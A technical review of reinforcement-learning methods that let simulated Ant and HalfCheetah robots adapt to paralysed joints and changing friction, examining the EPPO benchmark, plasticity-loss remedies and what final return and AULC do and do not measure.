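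Differences in training complicate the comparison with the older methods. ε-WM was trained on 40-step predictions, while GrBAL, ReBAL and MOLe were trained on one-step predictions, as in their original papers. The planner uses 30-step predictions, which favours training on longer ones. The MLP, a plain network, was also trained on 40-step predictions, so ε-WM's 25-point lead over it is better evidence that adaptation helped. GrBAL scored below the MLP, although it had beaten models without adaptation in its own paper. That earlier advantage may depend on the planner, the training data or the tasks.

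### The data each agent could use

The budgets below differ in both type and size. The ε-WM training set has 288 sequences of 300 steps, or 72 minutes of simulated movement.

| Study and agent | Experience before the test | Data used to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Shedivat and colleagues, meta-learned policy | PPO training on 12 leg pairs | Up to three episodes, three gradient steps |
| Nagabandi and colleagues, GrBAL on HalfCheetah | 1.5–3 hours | 32 steps, one gradient step |
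| Nagabandi and colleagues, GrBAL on Ant | 1.5–3 hours | 16 steps, one gradient step |
| Hiraoka and colleagues, M3PO | 200,000 steps in the main comparison | Recent steps, no change of weights |
| Zhang and colleagues, ε-WM | 72 minutes | 64 steps, no gradient steps |

All five agents had trained on related faults, so adapting with little data after the fault does not mean they learned to handle it from scratch. Several only had to identify which fault from training had recurred. Nagabandi and colleagues ran the strictest tests in this group, disabling a joint or leg that had never failed in training.

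### Detecting the fault, relearning the body and finding a gait

To recover, an agent has to detect that its body has changed, learn how the changed body responds to commands, and find a gait that suits it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (Anne, Wilkinson and Li, 2021) describes an agent that handles these problems in separate steps. It controls a four-legged robot simulated in PyBullet rather than MuJoCo, and stores a short list of numbers for each condition it has trained on. At every step, it picks the list that best fits the latest movements, adjusts that list and its model's weights to improve the fit, and then plans its next command.

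The four conditions were normal walking, a front right hip motor fixed in place, outside forces, and a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.8. That floor is more slippery than any in the 2025 benchmark. The adaptive agent covered 5.1 metres on average, compared with 2.6 metres for an agent trained only on normal walking. The adaptive agent had trained on all four conditions, so picking the right list may account for much of the gain. The distance does not show how much the later adjustment added.

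The ε-WM study includes separate evidence for each problem. To test detection, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to identify the failed joint from the model's internal states. Its balanced accuracy was 89% with the fast state and 56% with the much smaller slow state, compared with 20% for guessing. Both states therefore contain information about which joint failed, though this does not prove that the planner benefits from it.

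Prediction error measures how well the model has relearned the body. Across five simulated datasets, which include robot arms as well as walkers, ε-WM's error fell by 59% within four steps of a change affecting its predictions. The best competing method on each dataset reduced error by 49% on average. Tests with parts of ε-WM switched off showed that the fast correction reached half its later effect after one step, the weighting of the three networks after three, and the slow correction after seven.

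The return depends on all three steps and on the planner. Across the eleven models, those with better predictions tended to earn higher returns, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but there were large exceptions. For example, MOLe and MTS3 had almost the same prediction error, yet MOLe moved forward and MTS3 ended with a negative return. Small errors in the states that matter for running may reduce the return more than larger errors in other states, and the planner may choose commands that the model wrongly predicts will work well.

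A fairly high return does not show that the agent detected the fault. The MLP sees only the current state and has no memory in which to record that a joint is paralysed, yet it earned 73% of ε-WM's return. It may have found movements that work tolerably well whichever joint is paralysed. When the return is low, the agent may have missed the fault, misjudged its effect or failed to find a gait.

Extra runs could separate these explanations. Telling the agent which joint has failed, as Xu and colleagues did with one of their HalfCheetah agents, removes the need for detection. Planning with the simulator itself, with the dead joint included, also removes model error, so any remaining shortfall comes from the planner or the damaged body. Agents that update a policy directly, such as the six-legged robot's, have no model of the body to check. Running such an agent with its updates switched off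 would show how much the updates add to the return, but not whether they help by identifying the fault or by improving the gait.

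## Continued training while joints weaken and floors change

The agents in the previous tests had seconds or a few episodes to adapt. In the "slippery" and "paralysis" benchmark from the preprint *Improving Plasticity in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025), an agent trains for 500,000 steps under each condition, or almost seven simulated hours, and carries its weights from one condition to the next. A high score therefore means that the agent relearned well, but it is little evidence of how a finished policy would cope with a failed joint without further training.

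### The sequences of tasks

In the half that varies friction, each of the fifteen friction values from 0.5 to 4.0 is one task. The tasks run in order of increasing friction in one version and decreasing friction in the other. Using two robots gives four variants, each 7.5 million steps long.

In the paralysis half, the torque capacity of the chosen joints runs through 100, 75, 50, 25, 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. These nine tasks take 4.5 million steps. The recovery is an addition to the test by Al-Shedivat and colleagues, which ended at zero. There are ten joint schemes:

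| Robot | Scheme | Weakened joints |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | back-one | Both joints of the back left leg |
| Ant | front-one | Both joints of the front left leg |
| Ant | back-two | All four joints of the back legs |
| Ant | front-two | All four joints of the front legs |
| Ant | parallel | All four joints of the left legs |
| Ant | cross | Both joints of the back right and front left legs |
| HalfCheetah | back-one | Back foot |
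| HalfCheetah | front-one | Front foot |
| HalfCheetah | cross-v1 | Back foot and front shin |
| HalfCheetah | cross-v2 | Back shin and front foot |

Only one task in each sequence has a fully paralysed joint. Two tasks use a healthy robot, and the other six use a weakened one.

The agent gets no signal when the task changes. Its policy and critic (the value network) are networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and no memory of earlier steps. The agent therefore has to adapt mainly by changing its weights. PPO updates them after every 2,048 steps, about 244 times per task.

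Akgül and colleagues run ten evaluation episodes every 20,000 steps and at the start and end of each task, then average the returns. The end-of-task evaluations give the final return, and the average over all of training gives the area under the learning curve (AULC).

The network starts the first task untrained and has half a million steps to learn to walk before conditions change. It may still be improving its first gait several tasks later, so rising returns can reflect ordinary learning as well as adaptation to the new conditions.

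### The origin of the slippery tasks

Dohare and colleagues used Slippery Ant, the forerunner of the slippery half, to study loss of plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity learns new tasks worse than it did earlier in training, even with plenty of new data. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that PPO's performance fell steeply as the friction kept changing.

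Three remedies did much better. L2 regularisation pulls all weights toward zero, and "shrink and perturb" also adds a little random noise. Continual backpropagation replaces little-used units with fresh ones. PPO with continual backpropagation did best, and its performance declined only slightly over time.

Later experiments kept the name "slippery" but used different friction ranges and different intervals between changes. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) follows the setup of Dohare and colleagues' 2024 paper. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) rebuilt the task in Brax, a physics engine that runs thousands of robots in parallel.

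| | Grieco and colleagues | Akgül and colleagues | McCutcheon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.02–2.0 | 0.5–4.0 | 0.02–2.0 |
| Order | Random | Steadily up or down | Random |
| Steps per floor | 2 million | 0.5 million | 20 million |
| Simulator | MuJoCo | MuJoCo | Brax |

The random draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so about 70% of them fall below 0.5, the lowest friction in the 2025 benchmark. Eight of the benchmark's fifteen floors have more friction than any floor in the other two studies. The benchmark changes friction by a factor of at most 1.5 from one floor to the next, while two random draws typically differ by a factor of four or five. Akgül and colleagues chose short tasks to make the changes harder to handle, but each change is smaller than in Slippery Ant.

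### A critic that predicts a distribution

Akgül and colleagues introduced the benchmark together with a method, evidential PPO (EPPO). Ordinary PPO's critic outputs one number per state and learns by minimising the squared error. EPPO's critic outputs four numbers, *ω*, *ν*, *α* and *β*, which define a distribution over the value *V*:

*σ*² ~ Inverse-Gamma(*α*, *β*)

*μ* ~ Normal(*ω*, *σ*²/*ν*)

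*V* ~ Normal(*μ*, *σ*²)

The best estimate of the value is *ω*. The variance around it has two parts:

var(*V*) = *β*/(*α* − 1) + *β*/(*ν*(*α* − 1))

The first part measures randomness that more data would not remove, and the second measures uncertainty that more data would reduce. For example, with *α* = 3, *β* = 150 and *ν* = 3, the two parts are 75 and 25, so the total variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10.

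Training adjusts the four outputs to make the observed returns likely under this distribution. A small extra term (weight 0.01) penalises implausible output values and keeps training stable. Once *μ* and *σ*² are averaged out, *V* follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. The heavy tails make returns far from the prediction less improbable, so these returns change the critic less.

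The loss formula shows by how much. If an observed return differs from *ω* by *Δ*, the push on *ω* is

(2*α* + 1) *ν* *Δ* / (*ν* *Δ*² + 2*β*(1 + *ν*))

while squared error gives a push of 2*Δ*. With the numbers above, an error of 10 produces a push of 0.14 and an error of 100 a push of 0.067. The error is ten times larger and the push is half as strong, whereas under squared error it would be ten times as strong. When a joint loses torque and returns fall far short of the predictions, EPPO's critic therefore moves its estimate cautiously, at least until its other three outputs adjust.

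### From uncertainty to an exploration bonus

PPO's usual estimate of an action's advantage adds up the critic's errors over the following steps:

*A*_t = sum over *l* ≥ 0 of (*γλ*)^*l* *δ*_{t+*l*}, where *δ*_t = *r*_t + *γ* *V*_{t+1} − *V*_t

Here *r* is the reward, *γ* = 0.99 discounts later rewards, and *λ* = 0.95 sets how far the estimate relies on observed rewards instead of the critic. Since EPPO treats *V* as uncertain, *A* is uncertain too. The method adds a bonus in proportion to its standard deviation:

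*A*_bonus = mean(*A*) + *κ* × standard deviation(*A*)

Akgül and colleagues test three variants. EPPO_mean sets *κ* to zero, so it has the new critic but no bonus. EPPO_cor uses the variance

var(*A*_t) = var(*V*_t) + ((1 − *λ*)/*λ*)² × sum over *l* ≥ 1 of (*γλ*)^(2*l*) var(*V*_{t+*l*})

The advantage is an average of one-step, two-step and longer estimates, all of which include the term *V*_t. EPPO_ind treats these estimates as independent, which multiplies var(*V*_t) by (1 − *λ*)/(1 + *λ*), or 1/39 when *λ* = 0.95. The preprint's main text omits *l* from the exponent 2*l*, but its appendix has the correct form.

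The two formulas give very different bonuses. If every state has a variance of 100, EPPO_cor gives the advantage a variance of 102, with 98% coming from the current state. EPPO_ind gives it a variance of 4.7, with 55% coming from the current state. For the same *κ*, EPPO_cor's bonus is therefore almost five times as large, while EPPO_ind gives more weight to future states.

This casts some doubt on the idea that the bonus directs exploration. Adding a number that depends only on the current state does not change the average direction of a policy-gradient update, because that state is the same whichever action the policy draws. PPO's clipping complicates this after the first small update on each batch. Still, only the uncertainty of later states can favour an action that leads to unfamiliar states, and in EPPO_cor this uncertainty makes up a small part of the bonus unless uncertainty varies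 greatly between states.

### The baselines and the average scores

The preprint compares EPPO with ordinary PPO and with proximal feature optimisation (PFO), a PPO variant from 2024. PFO extends PPO's limit on the size of each update to the network's internal features. *EPPO* (2025), the project page for the journal version, adds two more baselines:

- Continual backpropagation, the remedy from Slippery Ant, keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on its activity and its outgoing weights. At intervals it gives some of the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the fresh units do not immediately disturb the output.
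- PPO with distributional random network distillation (PPO_DRND) rewards curiosity. A network learns to predict the outputs of several fixed random networks, and poor predictions mark a state as unfamiliar and earn a bonus.

The table gives average final returns over 15 seeds. Each robot's figures for slippery conditions are averages of the rising and falling versions, calculated from the preprint. The project page gives only overall averages for the two added baselines.

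| Method | Slippery: Ant | Slippery: HalfCheetah | Slippery: all | Paralysis: Ant | Paralysis: HalfCheetah | Paralysis: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,349 | 2,602 | 2,475 | 2,254 | 2,394 | 2,310 |
| PFO | 2,617 | 2,126 | 2,371 | 2,435 | 2,288 | 2,376 |
| Continual backpropagation | – | – | 2,037 | – | – | 2,248 |
| PPO_DRND | – | – | 2,449 | – | – | 2,547 |
| EPPO_mean | 2,831 | 2,750 | 2,790 | 2,595 | 3,309 | 2,881 |
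| EPPO_cor | 2,893 | 3,347 | 3,120 | 2,683 | 3,573 | 3,039 |
| EPPO_ind | 2,841 | 3,265 | 3,053 | 2,720 | 3,605 | 3,074 |

The methods rank in the same order by overall average AULC in both halves. EPPO's largest gain is on the weakened HalfCheetah, where EPPO_ind beats PPO by 51%, compared with 21% on the weakened Ant. The paralysis average includes six Ant schemes and four HalfCheetah schemes, so it gives more weight to Ant, where EPPO helps less.

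EPPO_mean uses the critic without the bonus, which isolates the critic's contribution. In the paralysis experiments, the critic accounts for 571 of the 764 points by which EPPO_ind beats PPO, or about three-quarters. On slippery floors, it accounts for most of the Ant's gain but only about a fifth of HalfCheetah's.

According to the project page, the exploration bonus improves AULC by 42–44% on HalfCheetah's paralysis schemes. That figure compares EPPO with the best other baseline, so it also includes the critic's effect. Compared with EPPO_mean, the bonus in EPPO_ind raises the average AULC on those schemes from 3,146 to 3,403, or 8%.

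The new critic costs almost nothing to run. Training 15 seeds on every variant took 74.8 hours with PPO and 75.6 with EPPO_ind.

### Slippery Ant in 2026

The two 2026 studies show what loss of plasticity looks like over longer runs or larger changes in friction. McCutcheon and colleagues trained agents for 400 million steps on 20 successive floors, with 15 seeds per method. Their own method, calibrated partial resets (CPR), works like a gentle form of continual backpropagation. Every 1,000 updates, it moves each unit's incoming weights a little toward fresh random values:

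new weights = (1 − *r*) × old weights + *r* × random weights

It also shrinks the outgoing weights by the fraction *r*. In Slippery Ant, *r* is 1.5% for units of average or below-average usefulness, measured by the size of their gradients. For a unit 10% more useful than average, *r* is about 0.5%, and it falls quickly as usefulness rises further.

The next table gives interquartile means, which average the results from the middle half of the seeds. "Adam" is PPO with its usual optimiser and no protection against plasticity loss. ReDo and ReGraMa fully reset units that are inactive by their respective measures.

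| Method | Average over training | Return at 400 million steps | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | 6,051 | 7,494 | 8,380 |
| Continual backpropagation | 4,932 | 5,643 | 7,495 |
| ReGraMa | 3,741 | 4,635 | 6,804 |
| ReDo | 3,470 | 3,883 | 6,459 |
| Shrink and perturb | 3,469 | −341 | 7,812 |
| Adam | 1,958 | −1,921 | 8,034 |

Ordinary PPO learned to run well, with a peak return close to the best method's, but ended with a negative return. McCutcheon and colleagues define a collapse as a drop of at least 8,000 points from an earlier peak that lasts at least 4 million steps. CPR had no collapses in 15 runs. The 8,000-point threshold favours methods with low peaks, because returns rarely go below −2,000, so a run that never passes 6,000 will rarely fall far enough to count. With a threshold of 4,000, CPR still had no collapses, while Adam and each of the full-reset methods collapsed in more than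 40% of runs.

These returns aren't comparable with the 2025 benchmark's because the Brax version has different rewards and dynamics. McCutcheon and colleagues deliberately collected fairly small batches, and found that larger ones delayed the collapse of ordinary PPO without removing its cause.

Grieco and colleagues offer a different explanation, which centres on the policy's randomness. The bell curve behind each of PPO's commands has a centre *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and *σ* usually shrinks during training. The gradient of a command's log-probability with respect to *μ* is

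(*a* − *μ*)/*σ*²

A typical command *a* lies about *σ* from the centre, so the gradient's size is about 1/*σ*. When *σ* falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes ten times larger and the curvature of the loss, which grows with 1/*σ*², becomes a hundred times larger. A learning rate that was safe at the start can therefore overshoot badly.

To test this, Grieco and colleagues repeated the Slippery Ant experiments with 100 seeds and recorded *σ*. In ordinary PPO, *σ* collapsed along with the return. L2 regularisation, with or without continual backpropagation, prevented the return from collapsing and kept *σ* higher. They then trained ordinary PPO without L2 regularisation but forced *σ* to follow the values from the L2 runs. Its returns were comparable to those of the L2 agent.

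In another run, *σ* shrank as usual while the learning rate fell in proportion to *σ*². This avoided oversized updates and kept the gait from collapsing, but the policy stopped improving slightly above 2,000 points, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods.

On this task, Dohare and colleagues compared policies with their random variation switched on and found that continual backpropagation outperformed L2 regularisation alone. Grieco and colleagues switched the variation off and found the opposite, with returns about 20% lower for continual backpropagation. The two methods leave the policy with different amounts of randomness, which distorts the comparison when the variation is on.

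Grieco and colleagues' matched run supports the claim that a suitable schedule for *σ* is sufficient on this task. They go further and conclude that *σ* alone fully explains why the existing remedies work. However, L2 regularisation could still help in other ways, and McCutcheon and colleagues' results were not checked for *σ*.

### Whether preserved plasticity explains EPPO's gains

Akgül and colleagues argue in the journal abstract that the evidential critic preserves plasticity and that this helps the agent adapt. The project page supports the claim about plasticity with three measurements from the slippery tasks. Effective rank and stable rank estimate how many independent patterns a layer's units produce. If all 256 units in a layer rose and fell together, the rank would be 1. The third measurement is the share of dormant units, which are almost always inactive. McCutcheon and colleagues,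 for instance, count a unit as dormant if its average activity is below a tenth of the average for its layer.

Measured at the end of each task, EPPO's critics had higher ranks and fewer dormant units than the critics of all the baselines (p < 0.05). This is decent evidence that the critics differ, but a p-value does not show by how much. The measurements cover the slippery tasks, while EPPO's largest gains came in the paralysis tasks.

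Better movement could also make the critic look healthier. A robot that runs through many postures gives its critic more varied inputs than one that shuffles or lies still, and varied inputs activate more units. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports that on MountainCar, a simple control task, many units were silent from the start under every method because the observations barely varied. PPO's share of dormant units rose over successive tasks in every setting with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. But on HalfCheetah, where that study used another type of unit, almost no units were dormant. The dormant share therefore depends on the network and the task as well as on plasticity. Akgül and colleagues use ReLU units, so dormancy can at least occur in their HalfCheetah runs.

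Continual backpropagation's results are harder to reconcile with the plasticity explanation. The method is built to restore plasticity, so it should have helped if lost plasticity were PPO's main problem in the benchmark. Instead, it scored 18% below PPO on slippery floors and 3% below it under paralysis. On the 400-million-step task, where ordinary PPO collapsed, it came second. Poor settings could explain the benchmark scores, or the resets may have disrupted learning more than they helped in tasks of only 500,000 steps.

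PPO also fails in a different way. On HalfCheetah with a weakened front foot, the project page describes PPO and PFO as levelling off early rather than reaching a high return and then losing it. An early plateau can come from lost plasticity, but it would look the same if the agent never improved on a mediocre first gait. The length of the runs doesn't show which of these happened. Grieco and colleagues report that ordinary PPO collapses on Slippery Ant at around 4 million steps, and the benchmark's runs are long enough to reach that point. But the benchmark has milder friction changes, and its networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer and can itself reduce plasticity loss.

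Akgül and colleagues give two explanations of how the critic would preserve plasticity. According to the preprint, uncertainty rises when conditions change, which adds to the critic's loss and keeps its gradients from vanishing. According to the project page, the critic responds less strongly to large errors, which prevents very large updates from making its units inactive. The first explanation relies on stronger learning signals after a change, and the second on weaker ones. Both could be true for different outputs of the network, but the experiments do not distinguish between them.

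The first account also requires the critic's uncertainty to rise when friction or torque capacity changes. The critic doesn't receive either as an input, so in a familiar posture its uncertainty is initially the same on a new floor as on the old one. It can rise only when the robot reaches unfamiliar states or after the critic has been retrained on new returns. The preprint leaves open whether the uncertainties are accurate.

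A simpler possibility is that EPPO learns better than PPO even when nothing changes. Its critic is less sensitive to unusual returns, which could help any PPO agent. The PPO baseline may also have been weak. *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that many reported improvements over PPO on DeepMind's control tasks came largely from PPO baselines that performed below their potential. That study did not examine EPPO, but its tasks involve similar simulated robots.

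The preprint does not report two runs that would help explain EPPO's lead. Training PPO and EPPO for 4.5 million steps on a healthy robot would show how much of the lead exists without faults. Training a fresh network on each task for 500,000 steps would test plasticity directly, because a network that has lost plasticity should learn more slowly than a new one. It would also be easy to record *σ*, which would help show whether EPPO's bonus works by keeping the policy's commands varied.

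For now, the evidence that EPPO scores higher in this benchmark is much better than the evidence that plasticity is the reason.

### Joint faults in the later studies

Neither of the 2026 Slippery Ant studies uses the benchmark's paralysis tasks. Grieco and colleagues cite the benchmark and test a joint fault, but on a Panda robot arm. They trained the arm to reach target positions, locked its first joint, and continued training for 500 rounds. Some agents started this second phase with their shrunken *σ*, with or without a reward for randomness, and others started with *σ* reset to 1.

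With the reset, the agents had solved the task after 100 rounds (almost 10 million simulated steps). Agents using the other methods did clearly worse. On a physical arm, the reset policy averaged 0.045 over 50 target points and the alternatives about −0.01, on a scale that combines position and orientation errors. The physical test used one trained policy per method, so it does not measure variation between training runs.

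The arm experiment suggests that an agent that has stopped exploring may fail to relearn a task after a joint fault, even when the task is still possible. But a locked joint on an arm bolted to a table differs from a limp leg because the arm cannot fall over. The same reset would be easy to try in the paralysis tasks when a joint first loses torque.

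## What final return measures and what it hides

The 2025 "slippery" and "paralysis" benchmark reduces each run of several million steps to two averages, final return and area under the learning curve (AULC). EPPO leads on both. The averages combine results from mild and severe faults, two robots and several kinds of reward, so a method can lead for reasons other than moving better with a paralysed joint.

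### The two scores as formulas

Akgül and colleagues define the scores in words. Let *K* be the number of tasks in a sequence and *E*_k the average return over ten evaluation episodes at the end of task *k*. Let *R*_m be the same kind of average at the *m*-th of all *M* evaluations in the run. Then

final return = (1/*K*) × sum over *k* of *E*_k

AULC = (1/*M*) × sum over *m* of *R*_m

*K* is 9 in the paralysis half and 15 in the friction half. Each task has about 25 evaluations, one every 20,000 steps.

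Suppose one agent's return climbs steadily from 1,000 to 3,000 during a task, while another's reaches 3,000 almost at once. Both have a final return of 3,000 on that task, but their average returns are about 2,000 and 3,000, so the area under the learning curve (AULC) is higher for the faster agent. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in a grid world, describes its own version of this score as rewarding both early learning and good learning. A high AULC can therefore come from fast adaptation or from a high return throughout the task.

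Akgül and colleagues cite the AULC scores as evidence that EPPO's critic reaches its final performance sooner and makes training more stable. Dividing AULC by final return gives a rough check on speed. Under paralysis the ratio is about 92% for PPO, PFO and all three EPPO variants. On the friction tasks it is 97% for PPO and 95% for the EPPO variants. EPPO's higher AULC therefore mostly reflects its higher final return, not faster learning. The check is only rough because an agent that stalls early on a poor gait also has a ratio near 100%. AULC is also weak evidence of stability, since an agent whose returns swing between 1,000 and 5,000 can have the same AULC as one that stays at 3,000.

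### Mild and severe faults in one average

Only one of the nine paralysis tasks involves full paralysis, and the affected joints keep 56% of their torque capacity on average across the sequence. A policy that earns 3,000 in eight tasks and nothing at full paralysis has a final return of 2,667, the same as a policy that earns 2,667 in every task.

EPPO_ind's lead of 764 points over PPO could hide a similar pattern. If EPPO_ind had no advantage at full paralysis, an average lead of 860 points in the other eight tasks would produce the same 764-point lead. The tables contain only the averages, but Akgül and colleagues also plot the average return throughout training and mark the task changes, so readers can estimate the return at each severity by eye.

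Each severity except full paralysis also occurs twice. The robot has 25% capacity in the fourth task and again in the sixth, a million steps later. The healthy robot appears in the first and ninth tasks, four million steps apart. Comparing the two returns at the same severity would show whether the agent was still improving or had become worse at learning, but final return averages them.

The order of the tasks has a visible effect in the friction half. HalfCheetah runs on the same fifteen floors in both versions, yet the final returns differ:

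| Method | Friction falls | Friction rises |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,483 | 2,720 |
| PFO | 2,346 | 1,906 |
| EPPO_mean | 2,522 | 2,978 |
| EPPO_cor | 2,821 | 3,872 |
| EPPO_ind | 2,970 | 3,559 |

These scores therefore measure how well a policy learns along a particular sequence of floors, rather than how well it can perform on a set of them. EPPO_cor's gap of 1,051 points between the two versions may come partly from its exploration bonus, which the researchers gave a weight *κ* of 0.05 when friction fell and 0.1 when it rose. EPPO_ind used 0.1 in both versions and still scored 589 points higher when friction rose.

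### Two robots in one average

The next table gives the final return for each paralysis scheme. The last column is EPPO_ind's lead over PPO.

| Scheme | PPO | PFO | EPPO_mean | EPPO_cor | EPPO_ind | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, back-one | 2,261 | 2,503 | 2,709 | 2,891 | 2,977 | 716 |
| Ant, front-one | 2,253 | 2,337 | 2,649 | 3,020 | 2,956 | 703 |
| Ant, back-two | 2,188 | 2,454 | 2,533 | 2,400 | 2,327 | 139 |
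| Ant, front-two | 2,282 | 2,249 | 2,536 | 2,633 | 2,605 | 323 |
| Ant, parallel | 2,397 | 2,601 | 2,649 | 2,653 | 2,883 | 486 |
| Ant, cross | 2,144 | 2,467 | 2,495 | 2,500 | 2,570 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah, back-one | 2,504 | 2,275 | 3,320 | 3,696 | 3,718 | 1,214 |
| HalfCheetah, front-one | 2,115 | 2,577 | 3,540 | 3,724 | 3,892 | 1,777 |
| HalfCheetah, cross-v1 | 2,405 | 2,349 | 3,159 | 3,420 | 3,341 | 936 |
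| HalfCheetah, cross-v2 | 2,550 | 1,953 | 3,217 | 3,450 | 3,468 | 918 |

EPPO_ind's average lead is 466 points on Ant and 1,211 on HalfCheetah. The four HalfCheetah schemes account for about 63% of the overall lead. One of these, which weakens the front foot, accounts for 23% of the overall lead, although that foot's motor is the weakest of the six on DeepMind's version of the cheetah.

The lead is also smaller when the damage is greater. On Ant it averages 710 points with one weakened leg and 344 with two, and on HalfCheetah 1,496 points with one weakened joint and 927 with two. With both of Ant's back legs weakened, EPPO_ind scored 127 points below PFO. EPPO_mean was the best method there, so the exploration bonus appears to have lowered the return.

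PPO's scores barely change with the amount of damage. On Ant, it averaged 2,257 with one weakened leg and 2,253 with two, while EPPO_ind lost about 370 points when a second leg weakened. On HalfCheetah, PPO did slightly better with two weakened joints than with one, a difference well within the noise. PPO's score may be limited mainly by a mediocre gait that further damage hardly worsens. If so, much of EPPO's lead comes from running better in general, and less of it from handling the fault better.

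### Points for standing still

Akgül and colleagues chose the current versions of Ant and HalfCheetah because "these tasks do not reward the agent for maintaining stability". This is true of HalfCheetah, but the Farama Foundation's default settings for Ant include the healthy bonus of 1 point per step. The statement would also be true of Ant if the researchers had switched this bonus off, but they do not mention doing so.

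An Ant that stands still for a full episode collects at least 961 points, even after contact costs. That is more than a third of EPPO_ind's average of 2,720 on the paralysis schemes.

The bonus makes the effects of faults look smaller. An Ant that earns 3,000 in eight tasks and stands still in the ninth, at full paralysis, has a final return of about 2,778. Its score falls by only 7%, even though it cannot walk at all with the dead joints. The bonus also shrinks the relative differences between methods. EPPO_ind's return on Ant is 21% higher than PPO's, but about 37% higher after subtracting 1,000 points from each, assuming nearly all episodes run to full length.

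Robots can gain the same lead in return by moving in different ways. On Ant, the 466-point lead could come from travelling 23 metres further per episode or from gentler commands, since reducing all eight from 0.5 to about 0.37 saves that much control cost. Staying within the healthy heights for longer would also raise the return. HalfCheetah's figures are easier to interpret because its control cost cannot exceed 600 points per episode. At least 611 points of EPPO_ind's lead there must therefore come from forward movement, equivalent to at least 31 metres per episode.

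Gymnasium reports every reward term separately at each step, along with the robot's position. Researchers could therefore publish distance, control cost and healthy steps without further training.

### What the returns lack for comparison

A return at full paralysis is easier to judge next to two other returns. One comes from the same agent on a healthy robot, and the other from a specialist, a policy trained only on that fault. They give two ratios:

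retained share = return with the fault / return on the healthy robot

attained share = return with the fault / specialist's return with the fault

The following HalfCheetah figures are invented, with a specialist that earns 2,100 with the dead joint:

| | Healthy | Dead joint | Retained share | Attained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 95% |
| Policy B | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 86% |

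Policy A keeps only half of its healthy return, but its return with the fault is close to the specialist's, so most of its loss comes from the fault itself. Policy B keeps 90% of its healthy return because it was slow to begin with. Comparing the policies only by the share they keep would favour B, although A is faster with and without the fault. For Ant, both the share kept and the ratio to the specialist's return should exclude the points for standing still.

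The benchmark reports neither ratio. Its own healthy tasks are a poor reference because they end at different points in training from the full-paralysis task. The first healthy task ends after 500,000 steps, full paralysis after 2.5 million, and the last healthy task after 4.5 million. An agent that is still improving could therefore get a higher return with a paralysed joint than it did in its first healthy task. A separate run of 2.5 million steps on a healthy robot would make the comparison fair. A specialist trained for 2.5 million steps with the paralysed joint would show what return an agent can reach with the same amount of experience.

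Outside references would also help show whether the PPO baseline is weak, a problem that *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* identifies in other comparisons. If both PPO and EPPO earned far less return than a specialist, EPPO's lead over PPO would be real, but it would be weak evidence of how well a damaged robot can run.

### Noise between updates

A return measured at one moment depends on the last few changes to the network's weights. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023) studied this with 600 Ant policies in the Brax simulator, trained with PPO and two other algorithms. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, applied a different single update to each copy and measured its return. Every copy started from the same pose and acted without random variation, so the differences in return came entirely from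 the weights.

To count failures, Rahn and colleagues took the most common return after an update and recorded how often the return was less than half of it:

failure rate = P(0 ≤ *Y* < ½ × most common return)

where *Y* is the return after one random update. For many policies this rate was above zero, and it reached roughly 10%. Policies with similar average returns had very different failure rates. If one policy earns 3,000 after 90% of updates and nothing after the rest, its average is 2,700, the same as that of a policy that always earns 2,700.

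A lower average return can come from occasional accidents in an otherwise good gait. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the failing copies usually collected reward at the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep. Walker2d then fell, which ended its episode, while HalfCheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured the standard deviation of the returns after single updates for PPO policies trained on healthy robots in Brax. It was 106 points on Ant, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2d. They also tried a critic that predicts a distribution of returns, which is related to EPPO's critic but not the same. This lowered the standard deviation to 94 on Ant but raised it to 313 on HalfCheetah and 1,246 on Walker2d. Such a critic does not always make training steadier, so EPPO's stability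 has to be measured separately.

Final return averages out most of this noise. Each published figure in the paralysis half combines nine tasks and 15 seeds, or 135 separately updated policies. If the 265 points for HalfCheetah also applied to the damaged robots, updates would add about 23 points to the standard error of a scheme's final return. The return at a single severity averages 15 policies, so updates would add about 68 points to its standard error. Damaged robots may be closer to falling than healthy ones, which would make both figures larger.

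### Noise between episodes and seeds

Ten evaluation episodes can miss an occasional fall. A policy that falls in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance of completing ten without a fall, and about a 0.5% chance of completing 50. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes how too few episodes can make a policy look improved when its returns cluster around two values. Tests on a larger pool of starting conditions showed that 50 fixed ones were enough for that task. *Memory or a Clock?* measures this noise directly by freezing each saved policy and evaluating it several more times.

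Differences between training runs are much larger. PPO's standard error in the Ant back-one scheme is 325 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1,260 between seeds. PPO's standard errors on the six Ant schemes are two to more than three times as large as PFO's. Two invented sets of 15 runs show how differently such a result could arise:

| Set of runs | Mean | Standard error |
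|---|---|---|
| 13 runs at 2,700 and two at −600 | 2,260 | 300 |
| 15 runs evenly spaced from 300 to 4,200 | 2,250 | 322 |
| PPO as published | 2,261 | 325 |

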